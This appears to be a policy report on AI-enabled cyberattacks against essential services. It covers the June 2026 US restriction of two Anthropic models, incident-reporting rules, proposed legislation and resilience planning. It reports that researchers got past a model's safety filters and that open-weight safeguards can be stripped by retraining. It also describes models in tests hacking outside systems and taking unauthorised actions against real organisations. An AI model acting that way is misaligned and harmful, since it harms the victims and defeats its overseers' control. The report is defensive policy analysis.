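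The results of testing a nearly finished model apply to what customers will get. But if testers find a serious problem at that stage, the developer has little time to fix it without delaying the launch. Limiting staff access to a model may be the most useful rule, since the model can do harm inside a company long before anyone else can use it.

The framework's secrecy quickly drew objections. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over it on 3 September. Six days later, in a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unpublished on 13 October and that outsiders did not know whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments. Britain's AISI needs to know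 because it also tests American models.

Governments have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. Those reasons don't justify hiding who takes part, what is covered or how a company can appeal. Secrecy also makes the results less useful in an emergency. If a test shows that a new model can break into a common type of pump controller, water utilities need to know, but most utilities have nobody cleared to read a classified report. CISA would need to have a short unclassified version ready before the model is released.

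Critics on the left and the right doubt that companies can refuse government requests. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls hit Anthropic, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded the same day that the programme was licensing in practice. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic now serves as a threat to every developer, and that a president could use it to favour friends.

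The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence of pressure, but it is a single launch that happened before the framework existed. No public evidence shows what would happen to a company that declined to take part today. Still, a company that has seen a competitor lose two models in a day will treat most requests as orders. In an emergency, officials will probably get quick cooperation from the large American developers, but no rule sets what they may ask for, for how long, or who checks them.

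### Are the reporting deadlines fast enough?

Two US states and the European Union require developers to report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main deadlines for the states.

| Rule | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A critical safety incident |
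| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets two days for disrupted critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | A serious incident |

Suppose a developer realises at 9 a.m. on 11 January 2027 that criminals are using its model to break into power companies. If the case met every jurisdiction's definition of a reportable incident, the developer would have to report it in Brussels by 13 January, in New York by 14 January and in California by 26 January. An attacker working continuously, at three hours per break-in, could complete 24 break-ins before the New York deadline and 120 before the Californian one.

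The ordinary reporting deadlines are all too long to protect the first victims. New York's and Europe's could still help officials respond to a wave of attacks that lasts for weeks, like the one that began in September. Officials who received a report after three days would learn which tools the attackers use and which sector they target, and could warn companies not yet hit. California's 15-day deadline is more useful for an investigation than for an emergency response.

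The reporting triggers are a bigger problem than the deadlines. California's reporting rule covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which for cyberattacks means that the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the damage passed very high thresholds. An attack would probably not trigger a report if criminals supervised the model, or if they broke into 40 clinics and caused $20 million in damage.

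Europe's definition of a serious incident has a different gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the act defines the term only for AI systems, meaning complete products, while frontier developers' reporting duty covers models, the trained software inside those products. If an attacker builds a hacking tool around a developer's model, lawyers could dispute whether the developer has to report anything.

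Penalties could make companies more careful about reporting deadlines, but they don't expand the range of incidents that companies must report. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that follows the state laws closely but allows penalties of up to $1 million a day.

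A better rule for emergencies would separate the alert from the explanation. The developer would send CISA the targets and the attackers' IP addresses within a few hours of finding a pattern of attacks on essential services, even if no harm had occurred yet. The explanation could follow in two weeks. Europe already splits reports of exploited flaws this way.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made broader but weaker promises when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of control: controls on what models can do during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'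 Safety Accord*). They should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways.

The accord had no dates until 3 December. Each company is now due to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held the first meeting of its board committee, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had tested its controls.

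Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued in a coalition letter to Senate leaders that voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be compulsory. The accord could still prevent some incidents if companies give their auditors real access. It would help less during an attack, because none of its four layers requires a company to tell officials or victims that an attack is under way. The companies have agreed to meet regularly on standards, and they could use one of those meetings to decide how each will send an urgent warning, and to whom.

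### What three bills would add

Three proposals in Congress would replace AI developers' promises with legal requirements. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills described here and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, only seven weeks after the original draft. Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of the administration's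 current practice. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Requiring approval before release gives the government its strongest control, and it would at least be a public rule that companies could challenge in court. But the government would need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, ran out of time to review it. If five developers each submitted a new model every two months and each review took 30 days, CAISI would be testing two or three models at any time. In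 a national emergency, officials would want the same experts to help with the response.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, raised another objection at a hearing on 2 December, arguing that a regulation that takes two or three years to write may no longer fit the technology. This is a strong argument against putting a particular test or score into a statute, but a weaker one against giving an official a defined power to act, because that power can remain useful when the models change.

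The most useful power during an attack is to restrict part of the model attackers are already using, rather than to block a release. For example, officials may want the developer to suspend a feature for new customers for five days. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override. An order limiting one feature for a few days would fit those safeguards well and give a president an alternative to removing the whole model.

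### Models that nobody can recall

Almost everything so far assumes that the developer still controls the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see their requests, close their accounts or recall the copies.

The built-in safeguards don't last either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can get around them with cleverly worded requests, or remove them cheaply by training the model a little further. Users also sometimes weaken them by accident. A filter that runs as a separate program is even easier to avoid, because the user can leave it off. This matters for American policy because officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 largely on the strength of its filters, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, according to Nolan's sources, although the most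 capable ones come from Chinese companies that Washington worries about.

A developer can still make an open-weight model less dangerous before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. The model probably learned much of what an attacker needs from ordinary programming, which no developer can leave out of a useful coding model. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing material back in. Moonshot's measure is worth copying because it makes attacks somewhat harder, but it can't replace the other defences.

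Governments can still work with two kinds of company after an open-weight model is released. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users pay a hosting provider, which can watch for attacks and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. Firms that rent out computing power usually can't see what a customer's program does, but they can check customers' identities and cut off those the police have identified. These steps work best against the many attackers who want something cheap and easy, because a careful attacker can choose a provider in another country and a well-funded one can buy the hardware.

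The remaining protection has to come from defence. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed models by four to seven months, which gives defenders that long to use closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. This helps only if the fixes are also installed on the affected machines.

### When a developer's own model attacks

In the six months before the December hearing, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others hacked into outside systems during testing. Johnson describes a disagreement over who should be held responsible for these breaches. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said that companies building such models must also secure the systems they operate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the law could already require the people who run such tests to take reasonable care.

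Both assign the first duty to roughly the same party, which is sensible because whoever runs the test can stop the model at once and has the full record of what it did. That party isn't always the developer. Nolan reports that in Meta's case an outside company, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly, and that models in tests by Britain's AISI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. A government that tests models needs the same emergency procedure it expects of companies.

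Criminal law is a poor fit because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of these cases nobody had asked the model to do so. Section 4 of the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an order can't change what prosecutors must prove. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable. That would encourage care, but it might also lead a company's lawyers to delay notifying the victim while they assessed who could face prison. The liability in the SAFE AI draft carries less of that risk, because the company would owe money and could reduce the damage by notifying the victim early.

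The reporting laws also miss many of these cases, since California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Congress could close that gap by requiring whoever runs a test to stop the model, preserve the logs, and notify the victim and CISA the same day. Without that notice, the victim would have to treat the break-in as the work of an unknown attacker. With the logs, it could see which passwords the model had taken and which machines it had changed, and start repairs that day.

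## How do essential services keep running during an attack?

If 1,000 essential operators each have a 99% chance of keeping attackers out for a year, and the outcomes are independent, attackers will break into about ten of them on average. The chance that they break into none is less than 1 in 20,000. A plan therefore has to cover how people will get power, water and medical care while some systems are down.

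The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues that relying on digital skill alone to beat attackers "has a ceiling", and that AI may cause defenders to reach it sooner than expected. *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* (Geller, 2026) reports that analysts at the credit-rating agency Fitch also put resilience ahead of prevention for water and healthcare. Fitch is mainly concerned with whether a utility can repay its debts, and it has no security product to sell.

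### How one failure spreads

Most services can run without mains electricity for a while. These times are rough and vary widely between sites.

| Service | What keeps it going | What happens when that runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Batteries at the masts, often for a few hours | Customers and repair crews lose contact |
| Card payments | Generators at data centres, though many shop terminals stop at once | Shops can take only cash |
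| Water | Storage tanks, often for about a day | Pressure falls and dirt can enter the pipes |
| Hospitals | Generators, often with fuel for a few days | Staff must move patients or find more fuel |

On 28 April 2025, a voltage problem blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds, disrupting essential services much as the first hours of an attack could. Many shops took only cash, mobile coverage got worse as batteries ran down, and hospitals switched to generators. Grid operators restored almost all supply by the next morning. A second day would have been much harder because water tanks and generator fuel would have run low at the same time.

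A failure in one service can also disrupt a second service that the first depends on, making the original failure worse. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, some emergency power cuts hit equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which then produced even less electricity. Many gas companies had not filed the form that would have put them on the list of customers to protect.

After a complete blackout, engineers begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, often hydroelectric ones. They use these to start larger stations, reconnecting customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced. Control rooms, fuel supplies and the crews' radios need power early because the rest of the restart depends on them. Water pumps, emergency call centres and hospitals with failing generators should come next, followed by mobile masts and payment systems, and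 then all other customers.

Officials should rank sites by how long their reserves will last, as well as by importance. Suppose engineers can restore power to either a hospital or a pumping station tonight. The hospital has generator fuel for 48 hours, but the city's water tanks will be empty in eight. The pumping station should come first, because the hospital also needs water to clean its instruments and treat kidney patients.

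### What manual operation achieved in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had used phishing emails to enter the companies' office networks months earlier, then stolen passwords and learned how the control systems worked. On the afternoon of the 23rd, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while the operators watched. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

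They also made recovery difficult by wiping computers, damaging the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooding a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. The companies gave up on remote control, and engineers drove to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The power was back within about six hours, but the control systems took months to repair.

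Manual operation worked because the breakers had hand controls and the companies had crews nearby who knew how to use them. It also helped that the hackers had switched equipment off without destroying it. If they had wrecked large transformers, the crews would have had nothing to switch back on, and replacements can take months or longer to arrive.

Restoring power by hand takes far fewer people than running a grid by hand. Suppose a company has 30 substations and ten two-person crews, and each crew needs an hour per substation. Those twenty people can reconnect all the substations in three hours. Keeping one person at every substation around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, takes 90 people a day.

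### Preparing to work without the network

A utility usually has an office network for email and billing and an industrial network for its pumps or breakers. Data passes between the two, and equipment makers often connect from outside to do maintenance. To cut off the industrial network quickly, the utility must already have a list of every connection, know what stops working when each one is cut, and have decided who may give the order. It can keep some monitoring during the cutoff by installing one-way gateways, which let measurements out but no commands in.

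Disconnecting doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Leiserson (2026), in *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations*, warns that attackers are gaining access to essential services so that they can use it later. The article appeared on a site run by Claroty, which sells security for the systems behind these services, but the Ukrainian hackers had also gained access in advance. A utility should therefore look for intruders before an emergency.

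An offline backup is a copy that no computer on the network can reach, so ransomware can't lock it. For a water utility, that means copying the programs and settings in its pump controllers as well as its office files. In late July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states reported attacks to the FBI, according to *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026). In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,800 people, an attack affected a pump at the treatment plant. City crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes.

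A large organisation can't recover quickly. If a hospital has 40 terabytes of data and can restore one terabyte an hour, copying alone takes 40 hours, so managers need to decide in advance which records to restore first. Even having the attackers' decryption key may not save much time. When ransomware hit Ireland's health service in May 2021, the criminals handed over the key within a week, but staff still needed about four months to restore every server.

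Responders also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the damaged network, which the intruder may be monitoring. In the United States, officials and operators can register for priority on public telephone networks. This helps when lines are congested, but not when cell towers lose power. Satellite phones and shortwave radio can still work then, and CISA coordinates a shortwave network called SHARES. A printed list of phone numbers costs almost nothing and remains usable when the server that stores the contacts is locked.

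Power companies have long lent each other repair crews after storms, and the American industry later set up a similar scheme for cyberattacks. Like aid between countries, this scheme helps little when attackers hit every member at once, and borrowed engineers may not know the victim's equipment. Companies that use the same control systems should therefore pair up and sign confidentiality agreements before an attack.

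Governments can also call up soldiers and volunteers. Minnesota's governor sent National Guard cyber specialists to the city of Saint Paul after an attack in July 2025, and Estonia has a volunteer cyber unit in its Defence League. Reservists cost little between emergencies because they have other jobs, but many of those jobs are in the IT departments of banks and utilities. If a government calls up 100 reservists and 40 of them already defend organisations under attack, it gains only 60 extra responders, and some victims lose the people who know their systems best.

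### Estonia's minimum viable state

No country can maintain a tested fallback for everything. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026) argues that a state should choose in advance what must not fail. Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs helped write the paper but offers it as a contribution to debate, not as settled policy. Two of the ten authors, including Raieste, work for Nortal, a contractor that builds digital systems for governments. That is a reason for caution about the paper's advice to buy more heavily protected systems, although the other authors include the head of Estonia's cybersecurity agency and a university professor.

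The paper sets out six policies:

1. Designate the minimum viable state: name in law the functions that must not fail, and rehearse a fallback for each.
2. Harden the "trust backbone": protect the identity, signature and record systems that show whether an official act is genuine.
3. Enforce security standards: require independent audits, and let a regulator suspend an unsafe system as an aviation authority grounds aircraft.
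4. Defend at machine speed: give defenders legal authority before an attack, with court review afterwards.
5. Mobilise the country: plan professionals, reservists and public education as one workforce.
6. Tell the truth first: disclose incidents quickly, answer false rumours and put defensive tools under independent oversight.

The first policy sorts services into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption |
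|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Grid and water control, hospital and emergency-line systems, population registers, core payments | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, ports, large banks, the wider health system | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small businesses, local government back offices | Best effort, with limits |

Raieste and colleagues would put a function in the top tier only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something such as life, public order or the payment system, and the state has no acceptable way to run it in a reduced form. Officials would keep a register of each function's dependencies, their suppliers and their replacements. Raieste and colleagues also want to cap the list. The cap matters because every ministry will argue that its own service belongs there. The US list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors covers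 so much of the economy that it gives responders little help in setting priorities.

Estonia has tested part of this approach. In 2017 the government suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were. Estonia is now building a copy of its state systems in the cloud so that the government can work from abroad after an invasion, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026). These examples are more relevant to records, such as a land register, than to physical services, such as water pumping, which a government can't back up in another country.

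The fourth policy would let defenders act immediately on systems inside the country, under conditions set in advance by law. AI tools could contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. Raieste and colleagues acknowledge that a false alarm could cut off a hospital. A court could later award compensation, but that wouldn't undo the harm to a patient. The authority to act should therefore depend on how easily the action can be reversed. Software could block a stolen account by itself, but disconnecting a hospital should require approval from a named official who has first spoken to the hospital.

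### Utilities and hospitals without security staff

A rural utility with one technician can't run continuous audits or keep a control room staffed for a week of manual operation. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such operators "cyber-poor", meaning they lack incentives, information or resources. In September 2026 it began a 100-day project, the Fragile Foundations Sprint, in which volunteers with experience in industrial equipment, engineering and AI look for ways to protect services that keep people alive. The team will present its recommendations on 9 December, according to the institute's *100 Days Later* (2026).

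States can't easily fill the gap. *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that found state technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that giving small operators free software has limited value if nobody has time to run it. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) likewise calls for hands-on help for small water systems, with federal support.

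DEF CON Franklin is a volunteer programme that grew out of a hacker conference. It plans to pay security companies to protect rural water systems and is looking for charitable grants, but its founder says the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

Federal funding is available but limited. A 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, with at least a quarter for rural areas. Dividing all of that money evenly among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems would have given each one about $5,000 a year. Rural hospitals have a larger possible source, because a 2025 law provides $50 billion over five years for rural health and lets states spend some of it on cybersecurity, though medical needs compete for the same money.

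A $5,000 share is too little for one water system to hire a technician, but 200 systems that pooled their shares would have $1 million a year. That might pay for five engineers, who could each year spend about five working days on each system. In that time an engineer could take the pump controllers off the internet, make an offline backup and show staff how to restore it.

### When an outage looks like an attack

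At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November 2026, instability spread across 17 of the 22 US centres that guide aircraft between airports. The government halted departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Over three days, more than 18,000 flights were disrupted and 1.5 million passengers were affected (The Straits Times, 2026, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*). Stopping departures was still a successful fallback. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that controllers had landed over 4,000 planes without an incident (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

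Microsoft's email and office services had failed worldwide that week. On Monday, customers of Chase, Bank of America and other large banks reported outages, according to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026). An internal network at the National Security Agency also went down. A country trying to sabotage several sectors at once might produce the same pattern.

Officials' explanations of the cause changed from day to day. On the first evening, Mullin said there was no indication of a cyberattack but that officials were still investigating, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed overloaded old equipment, and over the weekend accused the network contractor, L3Harris, of incompetence. Mullin then repeated on television an unnamed technology executive's theory that AI was responsible, adding, "That kind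 of makes sense to me." Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, notes that this contradicted Duffy.

*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Mullin was "98 percent confident" at the 18 November hearing that foreign adversaries had not caused the outages. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, put it better, saying that "based on what we know today" these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes. L3Harris gave a fuller explanation of the ground stop only on 30 November. It said that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse, and that the network then received more messages than it could handle. The technology company HPE disputes the blame.

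Passengers couldn't wait 17 days for that explanation. Officials need to say something useful in the first hour, when they may know only what has stopped working. A good first statement might be: "Air traffic control has lost some communications. No flights will leave before 6 p.m., and planes in the air are landing normally. We don't know the cause and have found no sign of an attack so far. We will give another update at 5 p.m."

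"No sign of an attack so far" does not rule out an attack, because a skilled intruder can stay hidden for weeks. The strength of that evidence depends on who has looked. It was stronger on 18 November than on the first evening, because by then FBI cyber teams had spent days on the investigations.

Raieste and colleagues want public bodies and essential operators to disclose serious incidents within 24 hours, using templates written in advance. Each ministry would have one official channel that people know to check, which would also help if someone faked a video of a minister. Taiwan's ministries aim to answer a false rumour within roughly an hour. A 24-hour limit is reasonable for a first account of what failed, but passengers need to know much sooner that their flight won't leave. Technical details can wait longer if they would help other attackers.

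Engineers can begin the same way whatever the cause, by switching to the fallback, saving the logs and checking what changed recently. The cause matters when they restart, because reversing a faulty update may be enough, but reconnecting a system after an attack can let the intruder back in. They should therefore reconnect one part and watch it before they restore the rest.

Faster patching will probably cause more of these false alarms. Clayton linked the NSA outage to maintenance on PHP and told Congress to expect disruption as organisations patch and upgrade more often. Mullin proposed asking companies to warn customers before big upgrades. That would help as long as companies announce only the time of the work, because the PHP emergency showed what can happen when details of a flaw come out before the patch.

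### What fallback costs

Disconnecting systems can cause the interruption that an attacker wants. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the ransomware hit office computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline. This was an understandable precaution, because Colonial couldn't be sure that the attackers had not reached the pipeline's controls. The pipeline stayed closed for about five days, and many petrol stations in the American south-east ran out of fuel. A company that has already separated its office and control networks, and can check them quickly, has less need to shut everything down.

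Suppose that disconnecting a water plant causes one day of poor service, and that successful sabotage would cause 20. Disconnecting is worthwhile if it prevents sabotage that would otherwise have more than a 5% chance of happening. If the plant can run by hand with little loss of service, the threshold is lower, which is another reason to pay for manual controls.

AI may make those controls harder to keep. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks, much as utilities connected their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with attacks since. They expect AI to gradually replace workers and leave people fewer chances to step in. They also note that AI needs power, water and telecommunications to run. A grid company that relied on AI in a distant data centre to restart its network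 could face the same kind of circular dependency as the Texas gas suppliers.

Automation can still be worthwhile because software can spot a failing pump sooner than a person on a night shift. But a utility that counts the wages automation saves should also count the cost of keeping the manual fallback Ukraine used, which requires hand controls on the equipment and enough people within driving distance who still know how to use them.

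## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later. The government kept most of its evidence secret, but the companies, reporters and lawyers involved have published enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

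### From the Mythos announcement to an executive order

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Financial officials reacted first, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly called the heads of major US banks to emergency meetings. In London, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the NCSC held urgent talks. AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed all this as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results.

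The alarm changed policy in Washington. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule requiring AI companies to give the government their safety test results. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), by May 2026 the administration had drafted an executive order on testing new models, and it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign it on 21 May.

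President Trump called off the signing that day. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters, adding that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Semafor, the opponents found allies on the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff, while OpenAI supported the order. PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve it.

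The draft was never strict, since it ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) identifies one notable change, a cut in the government's early access to a new model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that companies would really be free to refuse.

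Agencies had until August to work out how to test models and deal with developers, so officials had no agreed procedure to follow when they became worried about a model in June.

### Fable 5's first four days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

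Officials were already uneasy about Glasswing's membership. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. When the company took several days to name the additions, officials began to consider export controls. One of the added organisations was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. It has only seven employees in China, according to Tom's Hardware, but its parent group has extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier, and the company did so immediately.

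The emergency lasted about a day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs it from unnamed sources on both sides. On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

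An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

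Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. In his letter, he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

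### How serious was the weakness?

Sacks gave the government's account on Saturday. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly". Sacks also said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable.

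In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

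Anthropic gave a more precise account after two more weeks of testing. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including one of its own small, older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The government and Anthropic both accept that Amazon got past a safeguard and that Anthropic left the model running after officials asked it to act. Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the bypass was, because it named the models it tested and the government published no tests. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with it. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report.

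The government's best argument is that a patient attacker might have got further with the method than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic replies that it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so a user who got past the outer part of the filter would reach only answers that were probably harmless. That is a sensible design, but only extensive testing can show how well it works. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours on such tests before the release without finding a general way around the safeguards.

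It is less clear that Amodei refused to fix the problem. Nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, and Anthropic developed one over the following two weeks. The real choice on Friday afternoon was whether to withdraw the model, and Sacks's account fits the known facts on that point.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the bypass. If true, this would have justified greater urgency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

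### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and daily talks followed. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

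Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, allowing more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. These included major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention any change for Fable 5.

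The model with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the government trusted a vetted list of users more than filters, but it does not fit well with the original complaint about a weakness in Fable 5's filters.

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that the controls on both models "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

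| Users | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public, Fable 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approved US institutions, Mythos 5 | Some | No | Yes, as Anthropic restored accounts | Yes |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Yes | No | Mythos 5 only | Yes |
| Foreign Glasswing partners, Mythos 5 | Some | No | No | Still in talks |

The last row shows that the government kept some influence after the legal control ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but it was still coordinating with officials first.

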